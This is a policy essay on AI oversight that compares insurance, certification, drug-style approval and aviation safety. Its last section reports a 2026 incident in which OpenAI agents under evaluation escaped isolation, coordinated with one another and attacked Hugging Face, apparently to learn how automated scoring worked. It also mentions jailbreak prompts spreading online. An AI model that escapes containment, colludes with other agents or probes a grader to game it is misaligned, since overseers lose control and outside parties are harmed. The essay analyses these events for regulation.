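But the standard has gaps. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its agents to submit and with which tools and data. A buyer could see the certificate and then use a version that nobody tested. Paperwork alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements.

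### Did cyber insurance make anyone safer?

Insurers have already tried to manage the risks of a fast-changing digital technology through their efforts to reduce cyberattacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that these efforts largely failed and that AI risks will be harder to manage.

Cyber insurers began with little data, because companies didn't have to report most attacks. As insurers built up records, attackers changed their methods. An unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many customers' premiums. Insurers also assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often didn't cover how a safeguard worked in practice. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, and better security earned little or no discount. An insurer that asked for a proper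 inspection risked losing the customer to a rival with an easier form.

Trout replies that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that AI is unusually easy to study because testers can attack a working system cheaply. He points out that nuclear insurers had very little data in the 1970s, yet their estimate of about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years was roughly right, while the government's estimate at the time was one per 20,000. He also says that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone). He thinks even a crude premium can do some good if it rises as a company uses more AI.

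Multi-factor authentication is the best evidence for Trout's view. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make it standard, but companies had other reasons to adopt it. Trout's observation that cyber insurance is profitable is weaker evidence, because insurers can profit from a growing danger by raising premiums. Comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones would be more informative.

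The most worrying part of the cyber record is that, after an attack, some insurers supplied lawyers who discouraged investigators from recording or sharing what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff used it in court. This can reduce what the insurer pays while leaving the customer just as vulnerable. Trout accepts this and says only government can fix it, through disclosure rules and clearer liability.

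CSIS also accepts much of the criticism, but concludes that cyber insurers failed because they never pooled their data or found a reliable way to inspect customers. It wants the government to build a database of AI incidents to avoid a repeat with AI. Schwarcz and Wolff favor mandatory reporting too. The remaining disagreement is whether insurers would use the data to demand better safeguards. Competition gives them a reason not to, and Trout and colleagues concede that insurers left to themselves tend to hoard data and relax their requirements to win customers.

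### A thousand claims at once

Even with better data, insurers would struggle to cover losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will almost never see more than 20. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and the losses can come only from a fault that hits every company at once. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It would need $1 billion ready while collecting perhaps $12.5 million a year in premiums.

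Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so the real market is closer to the second case than insurers would like. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start with a failure at one of these suppliers. The exclusion is sensible for insurers, but it removes much of their reason to look for faults in a model that employers, landlords and lenders all use.

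For the largest risks, Trout proposes a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The leading developers would insure one another, which would give them a reason to check one another's safety. He suggests that if they refused to form one, the government could require them to carry insurance for catastrophes.

### Who pays the tester?

AIUC writes the standard, tests the AI agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. The vendor chooses its auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and issued inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money by insuring bad agents.

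This answer is reasonable, and it also applied to Underwriters Laboratories, which charged manufacturers for tests but had the backing of fire insurers. How well it works for AIUC depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself, and Goldman reported that AIUC was working with insurance partners.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent verifiers, as Connecticut plans to do in a pilot from July 2027. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would still choose and pay them, and could shop around for a lenient one. CSIS replies that a license can be conditional on rules, such as a ban on staff owning shares in the companies they check. Such a ban would help, but a lenient verifier could still attract more business. Having the state assign the verifier would deal with Weil's objection more directly. (Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the licensing proposal, sponsored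 the CSIS paper.)

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulate how testing affects the AI market. Six imaginary AI companies divide their budgets among research, safety and product work over 40 monthly rounds. A tester publishes their benchmark scores, and investors, a regulator, the media and 51 groups of customers react. Language models make the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator in some runs, and simple rules make them in others. Because the researchers know each product's true abilities, they can measure the gap between its score and how well it serves the customers who need those abilities.

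The main experiment tested the effect of secrecy, not payment. Testers often keep part of a benchmark private so that companies can't train for it. In the runs with language models, switching from public to private versions narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three. One of those three was clinical reasoning, where the private version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the companies were already good at, and less for knowledge.

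In a much smaller experiment, the tester was run as a business. Companies could pay for up to ten attempts a round and keep the best score, and those that paid saw early how new benchmarks worked. Keeping the best of several attempts raises a score even if the product is no better. If results average 70 with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of ten will average about 76.

The researchers compared two pairs of runs that used language models. In both pairs, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction widened slightly when the tester charged fees. Market concentration fell in those runs but rose in 30 rule-based runs, though the rise could easily have been due to chance.

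Two pairs of runs are too few to establish much. The simulated tester also never goes easy on a paying client, so the experiment doesn't test the main worry about AIUC-1 and the licensed verifiers. But it does suggest a practical rule that certifiers should publish every attempt and refuse early access, which they could do while still charging fees. The problem has occurred in practice. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard.

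### Harm that never reaches the premium

A premium reflects the claims an insurer expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm its customers cause. The hiring program, for example, wrongly denies a million applicants a total of 5,000 interviews. If each interview is worth $1,000, the harm is $5 million. Suppose a $50,000 audit would find the fault. If the insurer expects no applicant to sue, the fault adds nothing to the premium and fixing it earns no discount. The insurer might even consider the audit a bad idea, because it would create evidence for a lawsuit.

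*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) finds that insurance has much less potential to reduce harm from small risks and product accidents than from catastrophes, mainly because market forces already push companies to take care. Those forces don't help job applicants rejected by a hiring program, because the employer chose the program and the applicants can't switch to another.

A one-in-ten chance of a $5 million judgment would raise the insurer's expected loss by $500,000, and the insurer might well demand the audit itself. This is why comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. But giving applicants a right to sue affects the premium only if the insurer expects someone to bring a claim.

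## Could AI models be approved the way drugs are?

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until it has tested the drug on people and persuaded the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the results justify selling it, so the regulator doesn't have to wait for an injured person to make a claim. A similar rule for AI might keep a harmful model off the market even if the people it would have harmed wouldn't have known to sue. Most proposals of this kind concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

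American drug approval rules developed over more than fifty years. A 1906 law let officials act against bad drugs only after they were on sale. Then elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people, and in 1938 Congress required companies to show that a drug was safe before marketing it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in countries that allowed it, Congress also required proof that a drug works. The FDA had refused to approve thalidomide, and according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), that refusal helped justify giving the agency more power.

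### From registration to recall

Suppose a company has developed a new drug for migraine. It has to go through six steps:

1. The company tests the drug on animals and registers it with the FDA as an investigational new drug, which it must do before giving it to people.
2. It runs trials in phases. Phase I looks for poisonous effects in people who don't have the disease. Phases II and III test whether the drug helps people with migraine and what side effects it has. The company and FDA staff agree on an "endpoint", which is the result that will count as success, such as fewer days of migraine each month.
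3. The company sends the FDA a dossier with the trial results, manufacturing data and other evidence.
4. FDA reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks and decide whether the company may sell the drug.
5. They also review the label, which uses the trial results to tell doctors what the drug is for and what dangers to watch for.
6. After approval, the FDA inspects factories, can require more trials, and collects evidence of side effects. It can have the label changed or take the drug off the market.

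The last step matters because trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. Doctors, insurers and manufacturers report "adverse events", which are medical problems in people who took the drug. A report doesn't show that the drug caused the problem. If a type of liver failure normally strikes one person in 100,000 each year, about two of every 200,000 patients will get it in a year even without the drug. Fifteen reports from that group in a year would be a good reason to investigate. The FDA also searches electronic health records for such patterns and can find problems that nobody reported.

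The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US government, has called for a similar reporting system for AI. But a rejected job applicant may not know that a program was involved, whereas a patient usually knows which drug she took, and her doctor can compare her with other patients. The AI Now Institute warns that information meant for the users of an AI system, such as employers, often does little to help the people the system evaluates. Employers are also unlikely to send in many reports, since they would be reporting problems with their own hiring.

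### Why tests need a veto

In *An FDA for AI*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation by the regulator's powers to require a company to test its product and to veto the company's next step based on the results. They argue that each power strengthens the other.

A regulator needs test results to decide which drugs to veto, and the veto gives companies more reason to run expensive trials and follow the regulator's methods. When permission to sell depends on the results, a company runs more tests than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company needs to convince itself. Companies also have a reason to earn the FDA's trust, since it may get their next drug approved sooner. Patents expire, so drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones.

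The FDA has less leverage once a drug is on sale. Companies had committed to 85 further studies of drugs that it approved in 2008. Carpenter and Ezell cite a finding that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments, or 31 percent. Some of the studies may have needed more time. Even so, any plan to release an AI model in exchange for a promise of later research runs the risk that the developer won't keep the promise.

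A veto might give AI developers an even stronger incentive than it gives drug companies. A developer that releases several models a year would need the regulator's goodwill again within months, and a blocked release would hurt far more than a fine, which the AI Now Institute says is often a routine expense for large technology companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of certain powerful models to report their test results, but didn't tie those reports to any approval decision.

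### What counts as one product?

Carpenter and Ezell then ask whether frontier AI meets the conditions that approval regulation needs to work. The first is a clearly defined unit to approve. Every patient given the drug in a trial takes the same molecule, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model is less stable, because a developer or customer can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or connect it to software that lets it run programs and browse the web. Either change may create new dangers. The regulator would never keep up if every change required a new approval, but if none did, the approved version would soon be one that nobody used.

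A model can also be dangerous before anyone sells it. A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief who copies an unreleased model's weights can use the model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. Drug law offers a partial precedent, since a drug company also needs the FDA's involvement long before it has anything to sell.

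Frontier AI comes closer to meeting the second condition, that regulators can identify the companies involved. Few developers can afford to train frontier models, and most of them are well known. Deployers are a bigger problem, because there are many more of them and they often lack the information needed to test a model properly. Doctors can also refuse to prescribe a drug they don't trust, but no comparable profession stands between AI models and the public.

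Their third condition is that tests can measure the risk. Many drugs strain the liver, so reviewers know to look for liver damage, and researchers know how often it leads to a transplant or death. Frontier models, however, might cause harm in ways nobody has thought of. Developers rely heavily on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for failures they can imagine, as banks did in their stress tests before 2008.

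This objection is strongest for catastrophes that have never happened. It is much weaker for discrimination, medical errors or known kinds of cyberattack, because testers can define and count them.

### Three thousand patients and a billion prompts

Counting has limits too. Suppose 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them has a serious reaction. If the true rate of serious reactions were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

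(1 − 0.001)^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

The trial therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, if there are no bad events in *n* independent cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*. A rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 1,000 serious reactions if a million people took the drug, so the FDA has to keep looking for side effects after approval.

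The same limit applies to an AI model that passes 3,000 test prompts, if real use resembles the test. But if people use the model a billion times, that limit allows up to a million failures. To reduce that number to 1,000, testers would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

Running three million prompts is far easier than recruiting three million patients, but judging the answers is difficult. People can't read that many carefully, so testers would probably have another model grade them. If the grader missed even a small share of the failures, a perfect score would be much weaker evidence than it seemed.

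Failures can also become more common after release even if the model stays the same. Someone who finds a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards can post it online for thousands of others to copy. A drug's side effects don't become more common just because one patient had them.

Most serious side effects are conditions that people also get without taking the drug, so a trial needs a control group. Suppose 1 percent of untreated patients would have a heart attack during the trial, and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent. With 1,500 patients in each group, there would be about 15 heart attacks in the untreated group and 22 or 23 in the treated group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Researchers would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect.

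Of all the parts of drug testing, AI regulators should most want to copy controlled comparison, because it can reveal harm that is hard to detect in individual cases. A patient who has a heart attack can't tell whether the drug caused it, but a large enough trial can show that the drug causes heart attacks. Similarly, a test could show that a hiring program lowers disabled applicants' chances of an interview by half a percentage point.

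The test would be easier to run than a drug trial, because a program can score the same application twice, once with a mention of a disability and once without, while a patient can't take both the drug and a placebo at the same time. Ten thousand such pairs would probably be enough to detect a half-point difference. Testers would still have to know what to vary. If the program penalized gaps in employment, which are more common among people who have been ill, changing only the mention of a disability would not reveal that penalty.

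Harm that builds up over time is harder to test for because a trial has to end. Drug researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, an early result that stands in for a later one. A cancer trial might measure whether tumors shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients live. For an online marketplace whose ranking program slowly shuts out new sellers, someone would first have to find an early measurement that predicts what the market will look like in ten years.

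### Seeing the tests and enforcing the rules

Regulators need good evidence to use a veto well, so Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether they could see what developers do. Companies have trouble hiding a drug trial because they must register the drug first, and hospitals and outside statisticians usually take part. An AI developer can run a test in private and not report a bad result. A regulator could reduce this problem by making developers register important tests in advance and sending its own staff to watch some of them.

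Regulators might notice the training of a frontier model even if the developer didn't report it, because it takes large data centers and a great deal of computing power. Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less. More efficient training methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more capable models. A threshold can also be too high from the start. The AI Now Institute objected in 2024 that the Biden order's threshold of 10^26 operations was just above the largest model then in use, so the reporting rule exempted every existing model.

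The last condition is enforcement. An unapproved drug is hard to sell in the United States, partly because health insurers won't pay for it. But an American can use a foreign AI model over the internet or download its weights, so one country's veto would have limited effect unless others had similar rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging. European countries used to have looser drug rules than the United States, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe became stricter rather than dragging American standards down through competition.

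They think the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for frontier AI are enforcement and the lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't consider such regulation impossible. Regulators developed drug approval over decades, as statistics and clinical research improved, and AI regulators might also start with lighter rules and learn from them. They acknowledge that with this approach, a government that waited to learn from the worst harms could act too late, because those harms might be hard to recover from.

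### Approving models or approving uses

*Safe before sale* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed two approvals. The first would cover foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The paper compared them to the FDA's riskiest class of medical devices and proposed that a regulator approve each one before release, because a fault in a foundation model can spread into many products. In high-risk areas, a second approval would cover the particular use. Developers would also have to notify regulators of large training runs, let outsiders audit their models, report incidents and near misses, and withdraw any model that proved harmful.

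The AI Now Institute, which held a workshop of experts on drugs and AI, came to a different view of the first gate, arguing that FDA-style approval suits applications better than foundation models. Reviewers can check whether a program that reads chest scans finds tumors, but they can't check a general-purpose model this way, because nobody knows everything it will be used for and its developer may make few specific claims about it. The institute would at least require clear documentation of these models, including their training data. It takes no position on whether the United States should create a new AI agency.

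The most useful idea to borrow from drug approval is requiring proof that a product works. Debates about AI policy mostly concern safety, but the FDA can't decide whether a side effect is acceptable without knowing how much good the drug does. Under a similar rule, the maker of a hiring program would have to show that employers choose better workers with it than without it. Regulators could keep a program that failed this test off the market even if nobody had proved that it was unfair. That would help a lot with diffuse harm, which is hard to prove.

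The two gates, one for the model and one for the products built on it, would catch different faults. A model that is very good at breaking into computers brings that ability to many products, so it makes sense to test for it once, before release. Whether a hiring program is fair depends partly on the employer's data and instructions, which a reviewer of the underlying model would never see. The Ada Lovelace Institute is therefore right to want both gates. But the first could only test for specific dangers, not weigh them against the benefits as the FDA does, because the benefits depend on how the model is used.

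Both institutes worry that the industry would gain too much influence over its regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute would fund the regulator partly through mandatory fees on developers. The FDA has charged drug companies fees since 1992, and the AI Now Institute considers this a weakness because the agency has to account for its budget to the companies it reviews. Without fees, however, a regulator of the FDA's size would need another large source of money. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024, about 17 times the 2023 budget of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of the law that applies to AI companies.

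### L-plates for medical AI

Medical regulators already have experience with AI, because hospitals use it to detect strokes and skin cancers. In 2025 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission to reconsider the rules. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on September 10, 2026.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI found that regulators had designed the existing rules for products that change little and can be assessed once. AI products may change quickly and perform differently from one hospital to another. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission also found that the rules make it hard for companies to update their models, even when a model needs an update to keep working well.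 Many makers of medical software classify it themselves as Class I, the lowest-risk category, so regulators know little about its risks and benefits.

A product's legal status also depends on what its maker intends it to do. HTN notes that some AI tools that only transcribe or summarize medical consultations don't count as medical devices in Britain. The model inside such a tool might still be able to suggest a diagnosis. One weakness of approving uses instead of models is that a doctor may use a tool for something its maker never submitted for approval.

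The commission's main answer is staged authorization, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits. If it proved safe and effective, the regulator would grant it fuller authorization. Monitoring would continue while the product was in use, and the public could look up any adverse incidents.

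Drug trials work in a similar way, since more people take the drug as the evidence improves. Unlike an AI model, though, a drug stays the same from one phase to the next. MHRA (2026), a report on the agency's program for testing ways to regulate AI devices, recommended clear guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a company describes which updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and the regulator can approve them all together. This wouldn't help with unexpected changes, but the regulator wouldn't have to review every routine update as a new product.

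The British government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). On the same day, the agency opened applications for the next phase of its testing program, which will focus on monitoring products after release (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). Staged authorization therefore has official support but no track record yet.

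Drug-style approval would be harder to use outside medicine. If a program reports a tumor on a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right, and a tumor it misses will often become apparent later. An employer who follows a program's ranking never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. To learn this, the employer would have to hire a few applicants at random, which few companies would do unless a regulator required it.

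### The FDA comparison in Washington

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order on AI models that might create security vulnerabilities. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that developers would release such models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The immediate worry was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which seemed to be very good at finding security holes in the world's software. Anthropic had given access only to selected partners.

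The administration's draft was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked version in which participation was voluntary for developers. The government would have had access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing.

President Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. He said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had spoken to him since the previous evening, according to a Washington Post report that Görgen cites.

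Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls it nearly identical to the earlier draft, though the review period fell from 90 days to 30. The order directs officials to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks and other cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The order again rules out mandatory licensing.

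Trump's executive order allows voluntary federal vetting of AI models. This isn't approval regulation, because officials can't require a developer to submit a model or stop its release if they find something alarming. They also look at only one kind of danger. The White House emphasized this, and said that overseeing all new models would be government overreach (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

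The order also lacks the openness of drug regulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classification may let the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Görgen objects that intelligence agencies would do the testing, whereas the FDA publishes its evaluations and people can challenge its decisions in court. The government has good reason to withhold a full account of what a model can break into, since it would help attackers, but it could still publish its rules for choosing models.

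OpenAI called the order an important step. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute approved of the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", as quoted in California Insider.

On September 1, Sacks told a meeting of the G20, a group of major economies, that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster. He said that drugs and aircraft can take years to win approval, while AI companies introduce new models every two months (IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026)).

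Five weeks later the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called for the kind of system that Sacks had rejected (Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He said on a podcast that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, a process that costs about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026)). He thinks AI's benefits are too great to stop developing it, but he guesses that governments may have only a year or two to prepare (Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026)).

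### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad release

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by delaying a good one. The first mistake is usually easier to see. Thalidomide's harms became widely known, but the harm from delay is spread across patients who die, rarely knowing that a drug awaiting approval could have saved them. An agency that officials and newspapers blame only for bad approvals will therefore tend to be too cautious.

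Suppose that delaying a new AI model by one month costs the public $500 million in lost benefits. If the review has a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster, it is worth the delay when the disaster would cost more than

$500 million ÷ 0.01 = $50 billion.

Sacks and Hinton would put very different numbers into this calculation. Hinton fears disasters far larger than $50 billion, while Sacks could answer that a review is unlikely to prevent one. The quality of the tests matters as much as the size of the danger, because if reviewers have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster, that disaster would have to cost $5 trillion to justify the same delay. The lack of good indicators of catastrophic risk is therefore a serious problem for Hinton's proposal.

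Money is probably a smaller obstacle than time, at least for the largest developers. Sacks told the G20 meeting that about $800 billion was going into AI infrastructure this year. Spending Hinton's billion dollars on testing each of ten frontier models would take a little over 1 percent of that. But a six-month review would be a severe burden for a developer that releases a model every two months, because three newer models would be ready before the first one reached the public. A 30-day review would cause much less delay, especially if the developer could continue other preparations during it.

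An approval process could also hurt small companies. Sacks argued that the young founders of Google and Meta might never have gotten their products through one in Washington. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that high compliance costs could favor large companies and suggests lighter requirements for developers with fewer users. This seems reasonable for most products, but a small company could release a very dangerous model, so the number of users shouldn't be the only test.

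Sacks also said that existing laws cover fraud, discrimination, privacy violations and defective products. They do, but most are enforced only after someone notices that something has gone wrong. The AI Now Institute observes that enforcement against AI companies often begins with a journalist, an outside researcher or a whistleblower. It often comes too late to repair the harm.

Supporters of regulation also appeal to innovation. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, argues that much useful innovation can't happen without institutions that people trust to evaluate AI. This is persuasive for hospitals, which have good reason to avoid unchecked diagnostic tools, but less so for chatbots, which attracted hundreds of millions of users without any such approval.

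Sacks said that governments could consider more transparency requirements and audits, which the Ada Lovelace Institute also wants. Their main disagreement is over whether a regulator should be able to veto a model's release. Developers sometimes hold back models themselves. IT之家 reported that OpenAI had recently shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. A veto would matter if a developer saw similar results but wanted to release its model anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to release one.

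The case for a veto is strongest when a release can't be undone. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within minutes of finding a serious fault, which is faster than any drug recall. Once it has published the model's weights, it can't get them back. A regulator with limited staff could concentrate on dangerous models whose weights a developer plans to publish, and rely more on close monitoring for the rest.

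## What can AI oversight learn from aviation?

Like a new drug, a new airliner needs a regulator's approval before it can carry passengers. Aviation also has two good ways to learn from mistakes after approval. Pilots can report near misses in confidence, and an independent body investigates crashes.

Flying has become much safer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reported in 2018 that US airline deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen 95 percent in two decades. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade group, counted one accident worldwide for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. Better engines, navigation and pilot training also contributed, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from regulation.

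### Certificates, near misses and crash investigations

To certify a new aircraft design, the FAA and the manufacturer first settle which safety standards apply. The manufacturer then has to show, through calculations, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets them. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The FAA must also approve major changes to the design. If a dangerous defect turns up later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive requiring the owner of every affected aircraft to deal with it.

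Near-miss reporting grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

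In 1976 the FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

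These reports are useful because close calls are much more common than crashes. Suppose a confusing chart leads to 200 close calls a year, and one close call in 1,000 ends in a crash. The chart will cause a crash every five years on average. If pilots report only a tenth of the close calls, analysts will still have 20 reports in the first year.

When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. Because it doesn't write aviation rules or certify aircraft, as the FAA does, it can criticize the FAA as freely as it criticizes an airline. Its investigators recover the flight recorders, examine the wreckage and interview witnesses, and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The board then publishes a probable cause and recommendations. People who sue for damages can't use the board's report as evidence, but they can use the facts its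 investigators collected.

The National Transportation Safety Board can't make anyone follow its recommendations. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the House of Representatives drafted a package of reforms. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the package's requirements "watered-down" and said it was misleading to claim they met the board's recommendations, according to AM 590 The Answer's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as 'watered-down'* (2026).

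### How Boeing helped certify the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s, and Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people.

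*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the MAX as one example of a disaster whose lessons AI developers haven't learned. According to the paper, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities connected with the new software. Boeing argued to regulators that the system had already worked on a military tanker, but the airliner's version had important differences that nobody explained to pilots.

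In 2020 the House transportation committee found that Boeing had an early warning about MCAS. In a simulator, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system switched on unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.

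AI developers do an even larger share of their own checking, since no American agency certifies frontier models. A future regulator might also have to rely on developers' employees, who know the models best. Manufacturers had helped to certify earlier airliners that turned out to be very safe, so the MAX doesn't prove that this arrangement can never work. But the regulator needs enough experts of its own to question what those employees report, and the employees who act for it have to be able to report bad news without endangering their careers. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfered with those employees.

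AI developers could easily repeat Boeing's argument about the tanker. For example, a developer might test a model as a chatbot, then cite the good results when giving the model control of customers' email and bank accounts. The model may be identical, but it can do much more damage with that access.

Certification can also miss failures that no single part causes. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, many people blamed the pilots, because the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognized. Kroll and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who traces the main causes to the way the crew and the automation interacted, which no certificate covered. A hospital that expects a nurse to catch a medical chatbot's mistakes could expose the nurse to the same kind of blame.

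### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in?

Tests of one AI agent at a time might also have missed what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit flawed software when agents broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that the models were its own. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that they could have been much worse if agents had behaved similarly inside a hospital or a power grid.

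OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate: two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

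They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR instead concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated scoring worked. Protecting the solutions better would therefore leave the main reason for a repeat attack in place.

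The investigators couldn't settle several other questions. OpenAI limited them to events between June 26 and July 13, and excluded incidents during earlier training, a later break-in to its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also didn't know why many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12.

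The period they could examine left out important events. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, starting in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. An air accident investigator would want to know who heard about that and why it didn't lead to more action. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar pattern before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned about launching in the cold, but NASA and its contractor had come to accept signs of trouble as normal because they had not yet led to disaster.

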